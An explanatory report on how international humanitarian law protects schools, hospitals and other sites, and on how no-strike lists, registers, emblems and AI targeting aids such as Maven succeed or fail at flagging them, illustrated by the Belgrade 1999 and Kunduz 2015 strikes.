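# Information about protected sites in decisions to use force: what operators are shown and how far they rely on it

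## Protected objects, the decision to attack, and the errors people make with automated aids

International humanitarian law (the law of war) forbids attacks on schools, hospitals, cultural sites and many other places unless they have lost their protection. Armed forces increasingly use software to find targets and to check whether a proposed target is, or is near, a protected object. A person still approves or refuses the attack, but often has little information beyond what staff and software supply, so it matters what the software shows and how far people trust it.

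The following case is invented. A naval base stands at the edge of a port town. Eight years ago the navy gave up a two-storey block in one corner of the compound and built a wall between the block and the rest of the base, and a primary school moved in. War breaks out. An analyst on the attacking side, looking for barracks, proposes the block as a target. The software that checks proposed targets holds a record of the naval base, drawn around the whole compound, and no record of a school. (A strike in 2026 hit a real school, in Minab in Iran.)

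### Which objects the law protects

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 52 prohibits making civilian objects the target of an attack, and defines them as all objects that are not military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The naval base meets both conditions and the school meets neither, regardless of what the block was eight years ago.

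Schools have this general protection and no article of their own in the Protocol. Some other objects have further rules on top of it.

| Object | Rule | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects in general, including schools and homes | Article 52 | When the object becomes a military objective under the two tests |
| Hospitals, other medical units, medical vehicles | Articles 12, 13 and 21 | When someone uses the unit, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and a warning has gone unheeded |
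| Monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples | Article 53; Hague Convention of 1954 | Article 53 states no exception; the Hague Convention allows a waiver for imperative military necessity |
| Food, crops, livestock, drinking water and irrigation works, against attacks meant to deny people their sustenance | Article 54 | When the adversary uses them solely to feed its armed forces, or uses them in direct support of military action and the attack would not be expected to starve civilians or force them to move |
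| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, where an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | Article 56 | When the work gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attack is the only feasible way to end it; a dam or dyke must also be serving something other than its normal function |

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected Objects and Property* also lists the natural environment, undefended towns and demilitarised zones.

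Hospitals are the clearest example of how protection ends. Suppose the block housed a clinic, and sailors began directing fire from its roof. That would be an act harmful to the enemy, but the attacker would still have to give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and could attack only if the warning went unheeded. Article 13 also lists things that do not count as harmful acts: staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients, armed guards, rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and soldiers who are there for medical reasons. A report of armed men in a hospital is therefore not enough to show that it has lost its protection.

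There is no equivalent for the school. If the navy moved sailors back in, the block could become a military objective through its use, and the attacker would owe only the general warning that Article 57 requires before attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". A record that correctly labels a building as a school or a hospital settles which rules apply, but a register is a poor source for whether the building is still protected.

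Article 56 can also bar an attack on a military objective because the objective is close to a dam. A base beside a school is not protected in this way, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm to the school and the people in it, and must refrain if that harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker who aims at a fuel depot on the base without knowing about the school will leave the school out of this assessment.

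### What the attacker has to find out

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) reviews the drafting history and later practice, and reports that "feasible" is usually read as practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A commander may therefore take into account that spending more time on each target means the same staff can review fewer targets.

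Wolf also splits verification into stages, which helps show where the school case goes wrong. The first stage is legal qualification, and naval barracks are lawful targets. Next, somebody chooses a method and a set of features for sorting buildings into targets and non-targets. The mistake occurs here, because the analyst has treated everything inside the old compound outline as part of the base. The sorting then follows this method without error, and the block gets the label "barracks". In the last stage, identification, the crew correctly confirms that the building in its sights is the one on the list.

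Unlike the school case, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war resulted from an error in identification. Wolf notes that the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building and had not judged the embassy itself to be a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, since sloppy identification can undo careful legal work. That seems right, and the school case shows the converse, because accurate aim did not correct the earlier error.

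Article 52 also requires the attacker, when it is unclear whether a place of worship, a home or a school is contributing to military action, to presume that it is not. An analyst who spots small goalposts in the yard behind the "barracks" has a reason to doubt. Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. If a drone's camera shows children crossing the yard ten minutes before impact, the attack has to stop.

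Both of these duties depend on somebody noticing something. The duty to verify is the one that sends people to look.

### Which states have accepted these duties

Additional Protocol I has 175 parties, compared with 196 for the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The 21 states outside it include the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Azerbaijan. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it.

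A state that has not joined the Protocol is still bound by many of its rules, because they are also customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. Protection for medical units is older than the Protocol. In 2017, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traced it to the Geneva Convention of 1864 and found that state practice now protects all medical units. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which every member of the United Nations has joined, requires a warning before a misused civilian hospital loses its protection. For the conduct of hostilities in general, the ICRC's casebook describes customary rules that parallel the Protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Wolf considers it likely that the duty to verify is one of these rules.

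States that are not party to the Protocol differ in what they accept. The United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) reports that Azerbaijan told the Secretary-General it had always taken the measures needed to carry out its customary obligations codified in the Protocol, though this is the government's account of its own conduct.

When the US Department of Defense first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. Academics and members of Congress criticized this position for years before the department reversed it in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders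 must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The revised text sets no fixed standard of proof but rules out mere speculation. Commanders may still attack with "some doubt" remaining if they believe in good faith that the target is a military objective and have taken feasible precautions to verify it.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, doubted that customary international law supports the change. Two members of Congress had wanted a stricter manual, complaining that it calls for "feasible precautions" rather than all feasible precautions, and the revision did not change that wording. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives the department's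 views and not necessarily those of the whole US government.

People can reasonably disagree about how far the American test departs from Article 52 in practice, since no commander is ever certain. For the school, the important words are "information available at the time". If a commander honestly believes the block is a barracks, and the staff have done the feasible checks, the attack may be lawful under the manual even though it kills pupils. Its lawfulness then depends heavily on what information reached the commander and whether anyone should have looked for more.

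### Who decides, and what the software does

Procedures differ between armed forces. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, add that the phases often overlap or loop back. The decision about the school runs mostly through the second and third, and in a simplified form it passes through these hands:

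1. An intelligence analyst studies images and records and nominates the block as a barracks.
2. Targeting staff check the nomination. An operator compares its location with the no-strike list, a military register of objects that may not be attacked, which specialists compile from intelligence and outside data. Others estimate the harm to the surroundings, and a legal adviser reviews the file.
3. The decision-maker, usually a commander, approves the attack, refuses it or sends it back with questions.
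4. An aircrew or missile unit carries it out. A crew that can see the target may still abort.

The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, so it extends well beyond the commander. The duty to cancel is not assigned to anyone in particular, which suggests that it applies to anyone able to stop the attack, including the crew. The American manual suggests precautions such as checking locations against no-strike lists, reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals, and gathering new images. Reviewing the block's file again after a month would be one such precaution.

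Few commanders see the raw intelligence. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, points out that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and value almost always rests on intelligence analysis. In the school case, the commander receives the word "barracks" but not the image showing the goalposts, which the analyst may or may not have enlarged. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm are there partly to ask about such details, but their numbers and independence can change. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Secretary Pete Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

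Software can be used at any of these steps. A decision-support system gathers or analyses information or recommends actions, while a person decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such systems: describing, predicting and recommending. A system describes when it labels the block "barracks" on a map, predicts when it forecasts the hours at which sailors will be inside, and recommends when it ranks the block third on tonight's target list. The US Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that American forces reportedly used to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran.

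Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. If the attacking side launched a drone programmed to strike whatever matched its stored profile of a barracks, and the school matched, the drone would strike the school. With a decision-support system, the same false match does harm only if a person acts on it.

In practice the line can blur. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the person who becomes a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. A formal approval step helps protect the school only if the person at that step might refuse. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and reject the common view that these systems merely assist. Drawing on reports about Israel's operations in Gaza, they argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting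 and nominating targets, which can displace human judgement in decisions with legal weight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### How people go wrong with automated aids

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Governments now name it as a risk in international texts on military AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) collects definitions from psychology for military use. These definitions describe people who watch the system and the task less closely than the system's accuracy or the task's importance warrants. In the school case, the commander has ten spare minutes and a recent photograph of the block in the file, but sees that the software shows no warning and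 doesn't open the photograph.

One of the two kinds of error that can come from relying on an automated aid is the commission error, which means following the aid's wrong advice. For example, the software labels a school "barracks, occupied" and recommends a strike, and the commander approves it although the photograph shows a playground. A commander would also make a commission error by refusing to attack a real ammunition store because the software wrongly placed a school there.

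An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, the software does not show a school, so nobody looks for one.

A bad outcome does not prove that anyone was biased. If the attacking side had no recent images, no time to get any and good reason to trust its records, the commander may have weighed all the available information and still been wrong because the records were faulty. To call the error automation bias, one has to show that better information was within reach and that the commander relied on the aid's output instead.

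Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects an automated aid's advice when following it would have been better. Suppose the records have been updated and the software correctly flags a proposed target as a protected object or as close to one. The commander remembers that the same software flagged an empty warehouse last week, and overrides the new flag.

Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and aversion to automation as distinct, but argue that a high level of bias rules out a high level of aversion. This must be true for a single piece of advice, but a system that checks targets can either flag a protected site or show nothing. A commander tired of false flags may dismiss them while still trusting a blank screen, which would be about the worst combination for a protected site such as a school.

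The aim is instead calibrated reliance, which means relying on an aid as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose the register contains 95% of schools that opened more than ten years ago but only 50% of those that opened since. A blank result is then fairly good evidence that an old building is not a school, but weak evidence for a building that changed hands eight years ago. A well-calibrated commander accepts the result for the old building and asks for a new image of the other. The system's overall accuracy would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

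A missing flag is easy to pass on. The operator runs the check, and the software finds no school near the block's coordinates and displays nothing, so the operator has nothing to report. The legal adviser therefore reviews an attack on a barracks, and may review it very well. The commander sees a military target that has been through its checks, and the crew confirms that this is the approved building. Nobody has made a false statement about a school, because nobody has had reason to think of one.

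A blank screen can mean that the software searched good records and found no school, but also that a school is missing from the records, that its record has the wrong coordinates, or that the search never ran. Unless the display distinguishes these cases, a busy person will tend to read all of them as "no school here". Two provisions of the Protocol rule out that inference. An army's failure to notify the enemy of a hospital's location does not excuse an attack on it, and a dam without the special orange marking keeps its protection.

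A missing flag is harder to catch than a wrong one because it gives people no claim to test. It also keeps other safeguards from taking effect. The presumption in favour of schools applies in case of doubt, and the duty to cancel an attack applies once the target's true status becomes apparent, but a missing flag neither raises doubt nor reveals that status. The error will remain until somebody looks outside the aid, by opening the photograph or asking how old the record is, and a screen with no flag makes both checks feel unnecessary.

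## Where information about protected sites comes from and how it goes out of date

A system that checks targets can find a school only if somebody has recorded it. Such records come from military lists and intelligence databases, heritage registers, aid organisations, emblems, maps and satellite images. A record can fail in four ways:

- It is absent, because nobody ever made one.
- It is wrongly placed: the site is on file, but the coordinates or the outline point somewhere else.
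- It is out of date, like the eight-year-old outline of the naval base in the port town.
- It is correct, but it is not connected to the system that the decision-maker uses.

These failures can combine, as they do for the port-town school.

### No-strike lists and the database behind them

The American rules for no-strike lists are in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that has had several editions. The latest public edition is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), and the 2009 edition is also public. Defense Daily describes the edition that followed the 2015 one as classified, so practice may have changed since then.

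The 2015 instruction sorts protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, covers medical facilities, schools, places of worship, cultural sites, cemeteries, embassies, the premises of international and aid organisations, refugee camps, prisons, dams, plants that could release toxic substances, and facilities that keep astronauts safe. Category II covers civilian housing, meeting places such as stadiums and markets, public utilities and services, and food storage.

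Each regional command keeps the list for its part of the world, and the commander approves it. Other agencies, allies and aid groups can supply information, and the instruction tells commands to expect it by fax, phone, email or in person. A nomination to the list should give the site's name, coordinates and perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the specialists who check and approve nominations. If a site is in danger, a command may list it before anyone has verified it.

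The list is essentially a selection from a larger intelligence database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which also holds military targets. Every facility in the MIDB has a code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital, and staff draft the list by searching for the codes used for protected sites. The code is therefore as important as the coordinates. If the database records the school block only as part of a naval base, the search will not find it.

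Staff must record a protected site on a military installation, such as a school, as a separate facility with its own outline and code. They must also assume that it serves its protected purpose unless they have confirmed otherwise. They can follow these rules only if someone has noticed the site.

The instruction calls for "frequent and routine reviews" of the list but sets no interval. It is stricter about images used to estimate collateral damage, which should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. According to a footnote, this is not a standard for refreshing the database. Staff could therefore use a month-old image with an eight-year-old database record and still satisfy the imagery rule.

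Coverage is also uneven. Staff building a list look first around known targets and areas of interest. If there are none, they work by size of city, starting with the national capital and regional capitals, then cities of more than 250,000, 100,000 and 20,000 people. Everywhere else, which would include a small port town, comes last.

The instruction also lists errors that DIA should look for, including inaccurate city-centre coordinates, one facility recorded under two numbers, and a wrong function code. Coordinates taken from imagery with a resolution of five or ten metres are not accurate enough for the automated tools that estimate collateral damage.

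A record can also go out of date after a site has lost its protection. Suppose fighters store weapons in a school. The command adds a second, hostile code to the school's record and can then take the school off the no-strike list. If twelve months pass with no sign that the building is becoming a school again, the command should work with analysts to delete the protected record, which leaves the building recorded only as a target. The analysts keep reviewing the site, but if pupils return in the fourteenth month, their safety depends on the analysts noticing.

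### Registers of cultural property

A division of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of religious, cultural, historical and several other types of site. It has separate function codes for museums, archives, shrines, ruins, monuments on military bases and family grave plots.

Civilian registers start with the state where the property is located. The 1999 Second Protocol to the Hague Convention provides for its parties to prepare inventories in peacetime, and it created an international list of property under enhanced protection. States apply to have property listed, and a committee of states that holds one ordinary session a year decides on the applications.

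Such a list is useful for a famous temple but much less so for a village shrine or a private archive, which the government may never put forward. It can also go out of date when collections are moved. If curators take a museum's holdings to a warehouse when war breaks out, the register will still show the museum, which is now empty, and the warehouse will probably look like any other.

### Locations that aid organisations report

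Aid organisations often tell armies where they are, a practice known as humanitarian notification or "deconfliction". The Norwegian Refugee Council describes three usual steps. An organisation sends the coordinates and a description of its site to the United Nations, typically to its humanitarian coordination office, OCHA. OCHA passes them to an agreed contact on each side. Ideally, the warring party then acknowledges receipt. The law of war does not mention such systems, and there is no standard model. According to Chatham House, there is also no uniform definition of a humanitarian facility, and OCHA's arrangements have mostly been with states, even in civil wars. Some medical charities, such as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), also notify the warring parties directly.

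In Yemen, a fixed site went on the no-strike list only after the Saudi-led coalition accepted it, according to the Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019). Under OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines* for Yemen, organisations could send additions and removals from Sunday to Wednesday each week, and OCHA gave them to the coalition's contact cell on Thursdays between nine and one. If a clinic moved on a Thursday afternoon, the coalition would receive its new location the following Thursday at the earliest. An ordinary state school might never enter such a system, because no aid organisation runs it.

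Critics object that notification gives a hostile army a list of hospitals to hit, or that the army will ignore it. Both worries have some support. OCHA warned organisations in Iraq that a third party might intercept what they sent over the internet. The Global Observatory reports that the coalition in Yemen bombed an MSF facility in June 2018 although the coalition received the facility's coordinates every week. OCHA's head still judged the system there "largely effective".

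The worst case is Syria, where many of the sites that organisations reported to the UN later came under attack, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre. After a UN inquiry, Secretary-General António Guterres concluded that the warring parties had failed in their duty to avoid attacks on listed facilities (UN News, 2020). The inquiry found it "highly probable" that the Syrian military had hit civilian targets, according to the BBC's *Syria War*. The government had earlier said that terrorist groups had taken over the facilities. It is harder to show that the attackers used the UN's list to find their targets. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre notes that the coordinates did not go directly to the Syrian government, and a hospital is not hard to find by other means.

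Humanitarian organisations reply that the duty to spare a hospital does not depend on notification. OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)*, written for Ukraine, states this explicitly, and the Norwegian Refugee Council adds that a notification is not a request for approval. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy group, criticised the Syria inquiry for dwelling on faults in the notification system, arguing that this shifted blame from the attackers to OCHA.

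This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but it doesn't help a clinic manager decide whether to send the coordinates. That decision depends largely on the army receiving them, because an army that wants to avoid hospitals can use the coordinates to do so, while one that wants to destroy hospitals may use them to find targets. In either case, an army that has the coordinates will find it harder to plead ignorance after an attack.

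### Emblems on roofs and on networks

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical sites, and a blue and white shield marks cultural property. Schools have no equivalent emblem. A civilian hospital needs the state's authorisation to display the medical emblem, but nobody inspects every roof. The emblem also helps only if an aircrew, an analyst or image-recognition software can detect it, which darkness alone may prevent.

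The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem since 2020. Its *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) describes the aim as extending the physical emblems to digital assets, so that attackers spare them in cyber operations. For example, a hospital's servers might carry a machine-readable sign that a military hacker could look for before doing damage.

A digital emblem works only if everyone can read it, so much of the effort goes into technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has formed a working group. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft, sets out a format for the emblem and a way to establish whether to trust it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, opened two work items in December 2025, and one of the resulting reports is scheduled for January 2028, according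 to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. The ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July 2026, under a title that described a move "to operational practice", according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

Participants have disagreed about who should be able to use the emblem. heise online's *DIEM* reports that at one IETF meeting, a former Reuters journalist argued for including the press. Red Cross representatives then wanted other groups to deal with users whom international law does not protect. SecurityWeek reports concerns, similar to those about notification, that the emblem could point attackers to soft targets or that attackers could display it falsely.

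The project marks only digital assets, not buildings, so it would not help an analyst check whether there is a hospital at a given pair of coordinates.

### Maps and images

Maps and satellite images are the easiest sources to get. The maps are made by commercial publishers and by volunteers, such as those who contribute to OpenStreetMap, who update them when they choose. No military authority has checked these maps. Satellite companies may photograph a town often, but the images show only the outside of buildings, so someone has to work out what each building is used for.

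Newer sources can fill some of the gaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software from the American company Palantir that searches the no-strike list along with other data the user selects. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding the locations of mobile phones, recent photographs from social media, and reports by aid groups. These sources also have gaps. For example, phone locations may not reveal a school at night, when its pupils are away.

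### Belgrade, 1999: the wrong place and an old address

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away.

The following account is the American one, which China did not accept (Time, *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*). Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented it in Beijing that June (U.S. State Department, *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet gave Congress much the same explanation in July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

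Intelligence officers had the agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but they needed coordinates for the bombs. They consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the agency or the embassy's current location. One officer then tried to work out the agency's location from three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east. He drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there followed the same pattern as those on the parallel streets. They didn't, and his method put the agency where the embassy stood. Soldiers learn this technique to find the rough position of something distant, and it is not suitable for aiming bombs.

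A check for protected sites could still have caught the mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every military and intelligence database that held it still had the old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, the phone book listed it, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Having several databases added no safety because staff had not built them independently, so the same old address appeared in each, including the "no-hit" list.

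The target's recorded location was therefore wrong, and the record of the embassy was out of date. If either record had been right, the embassy would probably have survived.

The reviews that followed were largely circular. The US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had put into the database, and they matched. The target was discussed at three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found it, and the file contained no warning that the location was uncertain.

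One intelligence officer had doubts. He had come across the nomination by chance and remembered that the agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for training before passing it on. He got back on 7 May and learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The people who took the call thought he meant that the building still belonged to the agency, even if it was not the headquarters.

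Tenet told Congress that the databases existed to catalogue "targets not non-targets", and that when resources were tight, maintaining them was often the first thing cut. He thought it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world. Officials later set up faster procedures for critical updates and promised to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, but the reporting requirement did not cover schools or clinics.

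### Kunduz, 2015: a correct record that did not reach the crew

The record of the MSF trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was accurate. MSF opened the hospital in 2011, and it had been on the American no-strike list since 28 October 2014. When the Taliban seized the city in late September 2015, MSF sent out the hospital's coordinates again, and at least 35 people in the American and allied commands received them by email before the strike on the hospital.

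Starting shortly after two in the morning on 3 October, an American AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at the hospital in half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The investigators, whose report is public with many passages blacked out, found that nobody in the crew or in the ground force knew that the building was a hospital. The record had several chances to reach them:

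1. During planning, the procedure for approving operations did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list. The officers who planned the Kunduz operation had access to it and did not consider it.
2. Before take-off, the air headquarters emailed a file with the hospital's location to a member of the crew. The aircraft left 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, and nobody confirmed that the file had arrived. It reached the crew member's computer on 4 October, the day after the strike.
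3. In flight, a communications system failed that was the crew's main potential source of no-strike data. Voice radio still worked, but headquarters did not read the locations out and the crew did not ask for them.
4. Over the city, the crew did not compare the building's coordinates with the list. They sent those coordinates to headquarters only a minute before firing, and the staff there did not plot them.

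All this mattered more because the crew was looking at the wrong building. Their target was a compound of the Afghan intelligence service, which Afghan forces planned to clear that night. The American ground commander had the coordinates from his Afghan partners and could not see the compound himself. The gunship had moved away from a threat on the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and when the crew entered the coordinates they saw a field. They picked out a large compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital, asked whether it was the target, and were told fifteen seconds later that it was.

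Once the aircraft was overhead again, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and saw the real target. The crew now had two candidates and asked for a description. The ground team, repeating what the Afghans had told them, described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, and later confirmed that the main building was T-shaped. This fitted the hospital well enough that the crew went back to it, even though the coordinates did not match. The crew had the correct coordinates for the target, and the no-strike list had the correct ones for the hospital. Checking their aim point against either would have exposed the error.

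The roof of the MSF trauma center in Kunduz had two MSF flags on it but no red cross, red crescent or red "H", and the investigators thought one of these might have prevented the attack. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* also notes that no emblem was readily visible to the crew in the dark.

MSF staff began telephoning at 02:19, eleven minutes after the first shots. The special operations headquarters realised at 02:25 that the site was a hospital, but the order to stop did not reach the gunship until 02:38.

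General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not find that they had committed a war crime, because the errors were unintentional. Investigators named 16 service members for possible discipline, and their commanders chose administrative penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. MSF responded that many questions remained open. Before the end of October 2015, the commands in Afghanistan had added the no-strike list to the procedure for approving operations.

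## How a system checks a proposed target against protected-site data

An automated check takes the location of a proposed target, searches one or more datasets for protected objects nearby, and raises a flag if it finds any. Each step involves choices made in advance, and the person who reads the result may know little about them.

One public example is the "collateral concern check" built by Palantir, the American company behind the Maven Smart System. Palantir's engineers showed it at an AI expo in Washington in 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported their description. *Target Workbench* (2023), Palantir's brochure for its targeting application, adds some detail. The account below rests on what the company says about its own product, and neither source gives an error rate.

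### From coordinates to a flag

A check starts from a location, which an analyst may enter as coordinates or by picking an object that image-recognition software has detected. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations of Maven in which a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Any check has to run at some point in that sequence, on the coordinates the program holds at the time, so small errors in them matter. If someone drops the digits after the third decimal place of a latitude, the point can move by up to 111 metres, which could easily put it on the wrong side of the wall in the port town.

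The software then searches for protected sites within a circle around the location. In Palantir's check, the user sets the radius. A sensible radius covers the reach of the weapon's effects plus the likely error in the coordinates of both the target and the protected site. A 100-metre circle would leave out a hospital 150 metres away, even if a large bomb could damage it.

A bigger circle is safer but picks up far more objects, because its area grows with the square of the radius. In a hypothetical city with two protected objects per square kilometre, scattered at random, a circle with a 200-metre radius has a 22% chance of containing at least one. At 500 metres the chance is 79%, so most checks would produce a flag. A bigger circle also can't make up for a record that is badly wrong. To pick up the Chinese embassy in Belgrade from its old address, the circle would have needed a radius of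 about four miles, which takes in much of the city.

Palantir's engineers say the check always searches the American no-strike list. Commanders choose which other datasets to add and how many times to run the check as a target moves towards approval, so two commands with the same software may run quite different checks. Optional AI tools can also scan documents, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians. A user confirms or rejects each detection, and later checks can include the confirmed ones. A news report about the new school in the port town could reach the check this way, but only if someone had connected that source and someone else had confirmed the detection.

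Matching the records is difficult because datasets can describe the same site differently. One dataset may record a hospital as a single point at its front gate, and another as an outline of the grounds. Software that measures the distance to the gate can miss a ward at the far end. Several datasets may also list the same hospital under different spellings, at points a few dozen metres apart. Merging these records keeps the screen readable, but a loose merging rule can combine records of two different sites. For example, a volunteer map may show a school at a point inside the military's outline of the naval base. If the software treats the two records as duplicates and keeps the official one, it will discard the only evidence that the school exists.

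The system also needs a rule for when to raise a flag. The simplest rule flags any protected object inside the circle. A stricter rule might flag only certain categories, require two datasets to agree, or ignore image detections below a chosen confidence score. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but can miss new sites, which tend to appear in one dataset before the others. Neither Palantir's engineers nor its brochure describes the matching method or the flag rule, though these largely determine how many protected objects the check will find.

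The system may show the result as an alert, a list or a shape on a map. The newsletter article *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a map that shows potential targets outlined in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Palantir advertises alerts about the "decay time" of intelligence (presumably how long it stays useful) and a display of how recent it is. Its brochure also describes a setting that requires particular approvals for sensitive targets. If these features work as advertised, an operator who checked the port-town block might at least see that the record was eight years old.

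### Recognising emblems and buildings in images

Image recognition could in principle find a hospital or school that is in no dataset, provided that something about it is visible.

The red cross is the easiest case for image-recognition software because it is simple and designed to stand out. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, picking out the crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This demonstrates that software can detect the emblem on a well-marked site, but not how often it would succeed at night or through smoke.

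*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes why protective emblems can be hard for a system to detect. A painted emblem shows up only in visible light, so an infrared camera may miss it. Low resolution, bad weather or a partly blocked view can also hide it from an ordinary camera. In one example, two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, can be told apart only by a few small crosses. The processors inside drones and missiles also have little computing power.

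Hinck and colleagues propose adding signals that a weapon can receive from far away. A hospital would broadcast a coded radar signal, and an approaching weapon would look up the position and code in a database. It would then exchange a radio signal with a tag at the hospital and break off the attack if everything matched. They estimate that this could give up to 30 seconds' notice before a missile arrived. However, the database could have the same gaps as any no-strike list, and the weapon might have no connection to it in flight. They suggest bringing in a person for unclear cases.

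*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security on 1 April 2026, argues that the US Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Most battlefield data show combat and lawful targets, so emblems and aid organisations' logos "appear to be absent" from the training data or to count as background noise. Aid convoys can also resemble military convoys because they often use armoured vehicles, communicate a great deal and stay in contact with armed groups.

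The article calls for pass/fail tests that a system fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also recommends that regional commanders confirm, before deploying a system, that testers have validated it for local conditions and local aid organisations.

The claim about training data is partly a guess, as the word "appear" indicates. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June, supports the broader complaint, warning that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. A pass/fail test for emblems seems easy to run and worth having, but testers would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise a system that never recommended a strike would pass. The test would not help protect schools, or hospitals without a cross, like the one in Kunduz.

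For unmarked buildings, software has to work from the building itself. Finding buildings of any kind is fairly easy. As early as 2017, *Mapping the world population one building at a time* reported that software using satellite images found between 86% (Madagascar) and 96% (India) of real buildings, a measure called recall. Between 91% (Rwanda) and 99% (India) of its detections were real buildings, a measure called precision. Neither measure shows whether software can tell a building used by pupils from one used by sailors.

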